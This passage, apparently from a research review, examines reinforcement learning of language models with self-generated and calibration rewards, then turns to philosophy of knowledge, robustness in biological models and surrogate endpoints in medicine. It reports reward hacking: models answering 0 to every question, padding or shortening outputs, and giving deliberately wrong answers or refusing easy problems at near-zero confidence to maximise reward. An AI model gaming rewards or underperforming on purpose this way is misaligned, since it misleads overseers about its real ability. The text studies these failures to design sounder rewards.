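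Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with the majority-vote reward. After 846 steps, the model answered 0 to a question about dissolving sucrose in water and to another about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases its reasoning had reached the correct result (68.4 grams of sucrose in the first) before it gave 0 as the final answer. All the sampled responses gave 0, so they earned the full reward.

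A model that answers 0 to everything earns the maximum majority-vote reward on every question without solving any of them. The theorem rules this out by assuming that majority answers never change.

He et al. also ran a deliberately extreme test. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, computed the rewards once, and then made 1,024 updates without refreshing them. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that the model converges as the formula predicts. But the formula does not explain why the model lost all ability on other problems, so something besides sharpening must have happened.

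### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. After the early gains, accuracy on these tests fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The rewards also matched those based on an answer key less and less often.

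They then looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question, and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for one pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the majority more reliably, so noisy votes can't be the main cause of the faster collapse. He and colleagues suggest that more responses strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

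A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable combination of settings found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that collapse is probably a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their search supports this for majority voting on one small model, but it covered only four settings. Self-certainty was a partial exception because it stayed stable regardless of the number of responses, though it barely improved the model.

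The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Responses became very short | Every additional token lowers the probability of the whole response |
| Low entropy and average log-probability | Responses became repetitive | Repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average |
| Self-certainty and majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly | These rewards push less directly towards particular tokens |

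If every token has probability 0.9, cutting a response from 100 tokens to 10 raises its overall probability from 0.003% to 35%. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage for short responses but can reward padding. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5 per token. Adding 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.059 without improving the reasoning. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and training makes it worse than selection does because the model learns to produce such responses more often.

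#### One problem at a time

To see what happens on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. They rewarded average log-probability, not agreement with the majority vote, so the experiment did not test the theorem directly. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token.

On 22 of the 25 problems, training didn't change whether the model's answer was right, and the model only became more confident. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

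The model's answers shifted toward the response with the highest reward. On the two problems that improved, the most confident of the eight sampled responses was usually right, even though the model's initial answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, the most confident response was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Training on this reward therefore resembles repeated best-of-N selection, in which the selected response gradually becomes the model's usual one. It can correct a mistake only if a correct response has higher confidence than the others to the same question.

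### When training on confidence helps

Collapse also depends on the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the sets of 32 never led to collapse and the sets of 512 always did.

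He and colleagues explain this by arguing that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half as large as with 512 problems. A simpler reason may also be that a model trained 600 times on the same 32 problems soon gives the same answer to each one every time. GRPO's adjusted rewards are then all zero, so without a KL penalty training practically stops. With 16,384 problems, the model trains on each one only about once and keeps receiving new rewards.

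Small training sets are useful for adapting a model to a particular group of questions. Training on 40 AMC problems without their answers improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, with no collapse. Because the AMC problems were known in advance, sampling many responses to each and taking a vote could have been used instead, but that would not have improved single responses to new problems.

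#### Learning from wrong answers

Training can help even when nearly all the majority votes are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 responses was wrong and made up more than 40% of them. After the first 100 steps, the majority vote was wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one per run, for which its most confident response was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, these two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers already knew that confidence favoured the right answer there. Training on wrong answers made the model more decisive in general, which helps on problems where its preferred answer is right, but it probably taught the model nothing true about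 mathematics.

Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the answer key with each model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the key was wrong, while a Llama model got worse results once the share reached 50%.

Those wrong labels stayed fixed during training. Majority-vote labels change with the model, so as a mistake appears in more responses, it can become the label more often, and training on that label can make it more common still. This feedback may explain why a model can still learn when many fixed labels are wrong but collapse when its own votes supply the labels.

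### Removing the wrong votes

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the damage comes from wrong votes. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using correct answers, majority votes, or only the majority votes that were correct. With plain majority voting, accuracy rose and then fell as usual, and the share of correct votes declined steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable.

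Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong votes are the main cause of collapse. The experiment supports this, but removing wrong votes requires an answer key. Removing them also takes away the reward for answering 0 to every question, except on questions where 0 is correct. We therefore can't tell whether the model's initial mistakes started the decline or most of the damage came from mistakes that training introduced.

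Some wrong votes do more harm than others. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. Majority voting gives the five an adjusted reward of +0.77 and the three −1.29. An answer key would reverse the signs, giving the five −0.77 and the three +1.29. But if the other three were also wrong, the key would give all eight an adjusted reward of zero.

Wang and colleagues measure the harm of a vote by the distance between these two lists of adjusted rewards. The distance is 5.66 when the other three responses are right and 2.83 when they are wrong. It is zero when all eight responses give the same wrong answer, because the model can learn nothing from either the vote or the answer key. Buying a correct label is most worthwhile when the model is usually wrong but sometimes finds the right answer.

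Wang and colleagues found that correcting the votes with the largest distances improved training more than any other selection rule they tried. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random. Computing the distance requires the answer key, so in practice they use small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and which corrections would help most. They report that with labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels.

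### Which models can learn from their own confidence

The initial model strongly affects how long training on confidence works. Rahman and colleagues tested two intrinsic rewards, majority voting and self-certainty, on mathematics and science. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extensive mathematical training. Self-certainty eventually caused collapse in every setting. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but stayed stable with majority voting.

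This conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail. The two groups used different models and data, and He and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward. The conflict makes it hard to recommend self-certainty as a safe choice, but it doesn't show that majority voting is always safer.

Further training before reinforcement learning can make a model more suitable for majority-vote training. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, and majority-vote training then improved its accuracy. It did not do so when they fine-tuned the model on the same problems with only final solutions. The largest gains came when they trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning it on the written-out reasoning.

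They attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning in a response supports its final answer. A language model judge rated the reasoning as faithful more often after the successful training. But this training also taught the model more about solving problems, so the experiment does not isolate faithfulness as the cause.

#### Collapse as a diagnostic

He and colleagues define the model collapse step as the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those an answer key would give. By then, nearly every response earns a reward for a wrong answer. In their fastest set-up, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families reached this point after 14 to 195 steps.

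Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when He and colleagues trained them with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a standard measure that compares a model's success with one attempt and with 256. Finding the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than fully training all seven models. A short collapse test could therefore help someone choose a model before expensive training. However, seven models is a small sample, and differences between the three model families may account for part of the correlation.

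He et al. list needing no correct answers as another advantage. Their definition contradicts this. Training can proceed without correct answers, but detecting the collapse their way means measuring how often the rewards match an answer key.

#### Larger models

Larger models were not more stable in He and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of a Llama-based mathematics model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt to wrong rewards more quickly. However, Qwen3 models were more stable than the older Qwen2.5 models, so size is only one factor.

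The largest models in their experiments and in those of Rahman and colleagues had 8 billion parameters. Two comparisons below that size are weak evidence about much larger models. A more knowledgeable model could start with more accurate votes, which would raise the plateau, but it could also learn more quickly to make its responses agree.

### Rewards from outside checks

The alternative is to base the reward on a check that does not depend on the model's confidence. A computer can run a program on test cases or compare a proposed solution to an integral with numerical values at selected points. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. Such checks are often much easier than finding the solution.

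He and colleagues argue that these rewards can support much longer training. A compiler does not become less reliable when the model becomes more confident, and wrong responses that fail the check earn nothing, even if they agree. This is a good argument for using an independent checker, but their experiment did not use one.

One experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a second prompt, and its verdict was the reward. Accuracy rose well above the level reached by training on average log-probability. Agreement between the model's verdicts and the true results fell at around 200 steps, then recovered and settled above 50%.

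The result suggests that a model's own judgment is a better reward when checking is easier than solving, but success also depended on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. These experiments did not test how long a model could train stably with a compiler or a proof checker.

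Outside checks also leave things out. A complete Countdown check confirms that the expression equals the target and that it uses each given number exactly once. If it checked only the value, a model could pass every puzzle with the target 24 by writing "24". Program tests have the same weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. They also give little evidence of whether the code is secure or easy to maintain unless someone writes tests for those properties.

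A proof checker is stricter, but it verifies only the formal statement it receives. If someone translates a question about positive whole numbers into a statement about every whole number that is both positive and negative, the statement is true because no such number exists. The checker will accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the original question. Systems that train on automatically translated problems therefore depend on the quality of the translation.

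Checking only the final answer doesn't ensure good reasoning either. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Llama-3.2-3B often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. Trained on only eight problems, it soon received nearly the full reward but improved much less on new problems than the Qwen models did.

Many questions, including most historical judgments and forecasts, can't be checked mechanically right away. For models that search for information, *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on both how common an answer is and how well the retrieved documents support it. A common answer then gets a lower reward if the documents don't support it, but the method can still reward a mistake that the documents repeat.

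## Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

Intrinsic rewards can be as high for a confident wrong answer as for a confident right one. A natural remedy is to have the model state its confidence with each answer, check the answer against a key, and reward a match between confidence and correctness. Whether this works depends on how we measure the match and on whether training can change the answer as well as the confidence.

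### Why honesty pays when the answer is fixed

A scoring rule grades a stated confidence $q$ against an outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is $(q-a)^2$. The log score is $-\ln q$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. Lower is better for both, so the reward is the negative of the score.

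A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best score on average. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q=p$. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and stating 1 earns −0.30. The log score is also proper, because the slope of its expected reward, $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=p$.

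Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the reward were minus the distance between $q$ and $a$, a model with a 0.7 chance of being correct would average −0.42 by stating 0.7 and −0.30 by stating 1, so training would encourage exaggeration.

The two proper rules differ most on wrong answers given with very high confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 99.9% receives a penalty of almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit.

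### When the model also chooses the answer

Reinforcement learning usually applies the reward to the whole response, so training can change the answer as well as the stated confidence. Under the Brier reward, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.8 earns −0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the maximum. The same is true of the log reward: a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum. Under either reward, so does "I don't know" with a confidence of 0, if the grader marks it wrong. Training can reinforce such responses even without any deliberate cheating.

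Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding 1 to the Brier reward for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

An honest attempt now earns $p^2$ on average, which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right. Adding 1 to the log reward doesn't have the same effect, because an honest attempt then earns $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. The table compares honest attempts with a deliberate error, which earns 0 (or almost 0, for the rescaled log reward) in every row.

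| Reward | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Brier plus 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Double-weight Brier plus 1 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Log plus 1 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Rescaled log plus 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general test for this loophole. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p\,f(q)+(1-p)\,g(q)$. If $f(q)$ is at least $g(q)$ at every confidence the model can state, increasing $p$ never lowers the expected reward. Under a proper rule, $f$ never falls and $g$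 never rises as confidence increases, so checking the lowest confidence is enough.

For Brier plus 1, the difference $f(q)-g(q)$ is $2q$, which is never negative. For log plus 1, it is $1+\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative below a confidence of about 0.27. The log reward passes Tan and colleagues' formal test on the range from 0.27 to 1, where a slightly better chance of success earns slightly more. But 0.27 is not a safe limit, because a model with a 50% chance of success still earns −0.19 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for failing on purpose. The correct threshold is 0.648, which the paper calculates separately by comparing honest effort with complete failure.

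The paper's rescaled log reward multiplies the log term by $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19. The 202 comes from the confidence scale in its experiments, where the lowest value is 1/202. A right answer with that confidence gains 1 for being correct and loses 1 through the log term, so it earns 0. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns slightly less than 0, so the reward passes the test. If the model could state confidences much closer to zero, a right answer could earn less than a wrong one.

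The safe rewards can be understood through a quiz that Kalai and colleagues describe. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Suppose a model takes many such quizzes with different values of $t$ and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. A model that overstates its confidence will answer quizzes where the penalty is too high, and one that understates it will skip quizzes worth answering. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward that passes their test is a weighted total of such quiz scores, plus constants that never favour wrong answers.

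### What training does with the loophole

Tan and colleagues trained small models with these rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B. Where they divided a test by difficulty, the table shows accuracy on the medium-difficulty questions. The hybrid reward in the last row is $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

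| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, some texts removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
| Brier alone or log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log plus 1 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 64.7% |
| Double-weight Brier plus 1 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |
| Brier plus 1 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Rescaled log plus 1 | 74.3% | 40.6% | 42.0% | 65.4% |
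| Brier-log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

The calibration rewards alone destroyed accuracy, as expected mathematically. The two unsafe combinations reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions. On HotpotQA with texts removed, double-weight Brier plus 1 lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

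But a model won't necessarily learn to do what the reward favors. On the hard BigMath problems, correctness-only training reached 32% accuracy, so under log plus 1, failing most of them on purpose should have earned more reward than trying. Accuracy fell only to 27%. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces, so a model that rarely gives up may take a long time to discover that giving up earns more. In a toy prediction task, Damani and colleagues told the model that it could give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Under log plus 1, it soon did so almost every time, with perfect calibration and zero accuracy. On HotpotQA, without that suggestion, the same reward gave 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for Brier plus 1.

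Passing the test for deliberate error doesn't guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, but the hybrid lost 17 percentage points on DeepMath. One possible reason is that it adds little reward for being right when confidence is low. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer gets only 0.11 more reward than a wrong one. The difference is 0.20 under Brier plus 1 and 0.59 under the rescaled log reward, which did best on DeepMath.

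#### Training confidence after accuracy

Training a model for accuracy first and for calibration afterwards does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this order with a model that states its confidence before it answers. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When told that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) were parallel and asked for x, which is −2, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. It also refused a simple trigonometry problem, with a confidence of 0.005.

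The reward compares the stated confidence with the share of right answers among several responses to the same question, rather than with a single outcome. A model that knew its success rate exactly would therefore lose very little reward by answering honestly. With 16 responses and a 50% chance of success, random variation in that share would reduce the reward by only 0.016 on average. Refusing probably increases the reward because a success rate of zero is much easier to predict than an intermediate one.

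Another solution is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response that states the confidence. Training on that reward then treats the answer as fixed, so the model again gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues tested this on a model they had already trained for accuracy. Accuracy was 62.0% when the Brier reward applied only to the confidence and the analysis just before it, and zero when it applied to the whole response.

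Li and colleagues simultaneously train the answer with a correctness reward and the stated confidence with a calibration reward. Compared with applying both rewards to the whole response, this reduced expected calibration error on programming tasks from 0.23 to 0.15, but it also lowered accuracy on mathematics from 52.8% to 49.9%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a similar method, DCPO, designed to keep the two goals from conflicting on the same tokens.

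### How well combined rewards work

Damani and colleagues compared Brier plus 1 with a correctness-only reward on three models. They removed some or all of the relevant texts from two thirds of the questions in their HotpotQA training set, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives results on questions similar to the training questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, Brier plus 1 | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, Brier plus 1 |
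|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a model could achieve much of this improvement by learning to state the same confidence on every question. Training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% every time would have lowered it to 0.24. The model's confidence also distinguished somewhat between its correct and incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. But OLMo-2's Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant confidence would have achieved, and Qwen3-8B's score of 0.28 was worse.

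In one case, token probabilities ranked answers at least as well as stated confidence did. After correctness-only training on HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens, which is closely related to the margin, had an AUROC of 0.72. Its calibration error was 0.36, so it was much less useful as an estimate of the chance that an answer was correct. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict correctness also ranked answers better than stated confidence did (0.78 against 0.67), but it required a second model.

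Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, later replicated the calibration gain but found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained three models on mathematics with the same reward. Calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.32 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.35 to 0.29 for a Llama-based reasoning model. Accuracy was 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points lower, respectively, than with correctness-only training. Their tests included harder competition problems than those of Damani and colleagues, and a reward that gives little credit for right answers at low confidence may be a particular disadvantage on such problems.

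Lee and Lee propose also asking the model how confident it is in its reasoning. Their reward penalises a gap between the two confidence levels when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the Llama model's accuracy loss to 2.8 points and improved calibration for all three models.

The new reward is no longer proper, however. If both penalties have weight 1, the best confidence to state in the answer is

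$$q=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

A model with a 50% chance of being right should then state 40%. Since the models were overconfident, some of the improvement may come from this general push towards lower numbers rather than from better judgment of the reasoning.

One attempt to use such a reward failed altogether. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 training steps, although its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune these runs. The reward also has little variation to act on if nearly all of a model's responses state the same confidence, which might explain the result.

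### Questions unlike the labelled ones

Combined rewards include correctness, so they can penalise a confident mistake even when every sampled response repeats it. They need an answer key or some other reliable check during training. If the key contains a common misconception, the model gets the highest reward for repeating it with high confidence. Random grading errors also distort stated confidence. If a grader rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is always right should state 90%. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, partly to avoid such errors.

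After training, we would like to use the model's stated confidence on questions that have no answer key. Experiments so far have tested this by training on one subject and measuring calibration on others. In seven comparisons, four by Damani and colleagues and three by Lee and Lee, correctness-only training left calibration errors of 0.29 to 0.53 on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Brier plus 1 lowered the errors to between 0.17 and 0.28. The improvement was consistent, but an average gap of around 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.71, so the ranking of answers by confidence was barely useful at worst and moderately good at best.

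Results also vary between subjects and models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model then had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, 0.16 on programming and 0.26 on factual questions. The 3-billion-parameter model had its highest error on programming, at 0.28, and an error of 0.14 on factual questions. No one could have predicted this difference from the mathematics results.

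Models trained with the combined reward can also state confidences that are inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, though less so than after correctness-only training.

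*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the combined reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, and recommends checking calibration on separate labelled data. A single check can mislead if those data are unusually easy. For example, the model rewarded only for correctness in *Beyond Binary Rewards* stated confidences of 85% to 100% on everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, only because it got about 90% of those questions right.

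## Testing whether a signal tracks truth or only stability

A signal that measures only an answer's stability can appear to track truth, because stable answers are more often right. Similarly, an overconfident model can look well calibrated if the questions are easy.

Suppose we collect 1,000 answers, ask each question again with several small disturbances, and call an answer stable if it never changes.

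| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| Unstable | 130 | 120 | 52% |
| All | 730 | 270 | 73% |

Stability helps predict correctness here. Accepting only the stable answers raises accuracy from 73% to 80% and still covers three quarters of the questions. Stability's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is 0.63.

Now suppose we make every answer stable without changing any of them, for example by storing the first answer to each question and returning it whenever the question is rephrased. All 1,000 answers are now stable, and 730 of them are still right. A rule that accepts stable answers therefore accepts everything, with 73% accuracy, and the AUROC of stability falls to 0.5. The model is as accurate as before, but we can no longer use stability to spot 120 of its errors.

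### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have long discussed what connects a belief to the truth, beyond its happening to be true. Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity* traces one answer to Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976), although it is most closely associated with Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). *Where Sensitivity Don't Work* (2018) lists Nozick's four conditions for knowing something: it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true.

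Most philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick applied it to a particular method of forming beliefs. It requires that the method would not still produce the belief if the belief were false.

Ernest Sosa objected in 1999 that sensitivity is too strict a requirement for knowledge. Someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, but would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way. Sosa proposed safety instead. A belief is safe if you would not easily hold it without it being true.

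A broken thermometer shows how safety and sensitivity differ. Suppose it is stuck at 20 degrees, and a dependable thermostat keeps the room at exactly that temperature. If you read the thermometer and believe the room is at 20 degrees, your belief is safe because it could not easily be false. It isn't sensitive, because the thermometer would still read 20 if the room were colder. The reading is also extremely stable, since shaking the thermometer or carrying it across the room doesn't change it.

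Resistance to flipping is different from both sensitivity and safety. We measure it by reordering the options or adding a typing error without changing the right answer. Sensitivity depends on whether the answer would change if the right answer were different, which these experiments don't test. Safety requires the belief to be true, so the 150 wrong answers that didn't flip are unsafe no matter how stable they are.

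*Modal Security* (2020) describes two ways a belief can fail to be safe. What we believe could easily have been false while we went on believing it, or the same method could easily have led us to believe something false. Only the second can happen in mathematics, because the sum of two numbers, for example, could not have been different. A right answer that survives many disturbances is fairly safe in this second sense, at least against those disturbances. So stability is roughly what we would have to add to a right answer to make it safe, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

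A belief can be useful without being sensitive. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* discusses someone who believes that a lottery ticket will lose because its chance of losing is 99.99%. The belief is almost certainly true, but the person would have the same reasons for it if the ticket were the winner. Similarly, a well-calibrated margin can match the share of answers that are correct without responding to an error in any particular answer.

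Whether the odds are a reliable way to judge a lottery ticket depends on how we got it. If a clerk who has seen the draw hands over only winning tickets, inferring from the odds that a ticket lost will be wrong every time, but comparing its number with the published results will still work. Choosing answers by confidence margin can similarly change the mix of answers.

### Does surviving many models confirm a result?

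Since the 1960s, biologists and philosophers have argued about a related inference, from agreement among models to truth. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that because every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, biologists should study the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, and he concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

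The word "independent" matters a great deal, as one of his own examples of a fragile result shows. Two quite different models imply that a species with a high growth rate $r$ will have a smaller average population. Levins traced both results to the same questionable feature, which is that a high $r$ also speeds up the crash when a population exceeds the number $K$ that its environment can support. He noted that adding deaths from outside predators, at a rate $p$, can reverse the result even in the simpler model. With this addition, the population $x$ changes at the rate

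$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K-x)}{K} - p\,x$$

and settles at $K(1-p/r)$. If $K$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 0.1, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. The original two models agreed because they shared an assumption, much as repeated samples from one language model agree because they share what the model has learned.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected the inference from agreement among models to truth. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober argued that their agreement is no evidence for the result. Levins was interested in models that are all partly false, so the first case would hardly ever arise.

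Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a partly false model also has a part that may be true. He divided each model into a core $C$ that all the models share and a part $V_i$ that varies. If every version implies the result $R$, and the varying parts cover all the admissible alternatives, then the core is enough:

$$(C \wedge V_1 \Rightarrow R),\;(C \wedge V_2 \Rightarrow R),\;\dots\quad\text{therefore}\quad C \Rightarrow R$$

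The agreement shows that $R$ does not depend on the simplifications. Whether $R$ is true then depends on whether $C$ is true, which Levins left to observation.

Later defenders disagree about how much more one can claim. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, examines a result about pesticides that kill both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey averages $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the prey become relatively more common. The same happens in models where the prey compete for resources or there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. Weisberg thinks that theorems of this kind, about what will happen if the shared structure is present, are likely to be true, though he does not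 regard robustness as a method of confirmation.

Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, calls robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". The philosopher Corey Dethier goes further, arguing that agreement among suitably varied models confirms a hypothesis just as agreement among varied experiments does.

Levins's reply seems the most useful for confidence signals. For a language model, the core is what it has learned about the subject, and the varying parts are the order of the options, the phrasing and the rounding. A stable answer follows from the core. This can be evidence that the answer is right, if stable answers are right more often than answers that depend on the order of the options. Among the 1,000 answers, they are (80% against 52%). But when the model has learned a misconception, the core is false, and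 reordering the options won't reveal the error.

### What medicine requires of a stand-in

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Trials that wait for deaths can be prohibitively long and expensive (Berger, 2004, *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*), so researchers often measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

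#### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly giving patients either a drug or a placebo. The abstract of its 1991 report, which appears on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* page, gives these deaths for the drugs encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months:

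| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

8.3% of the patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the same totals, and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% with a drug and 95% without.

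The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already worked by the surrogate measure before the comparison began. A study that measured only heartbeats would have reported a success. The 1991 report could not explain the additional deaths.

#### Prentice's criterion

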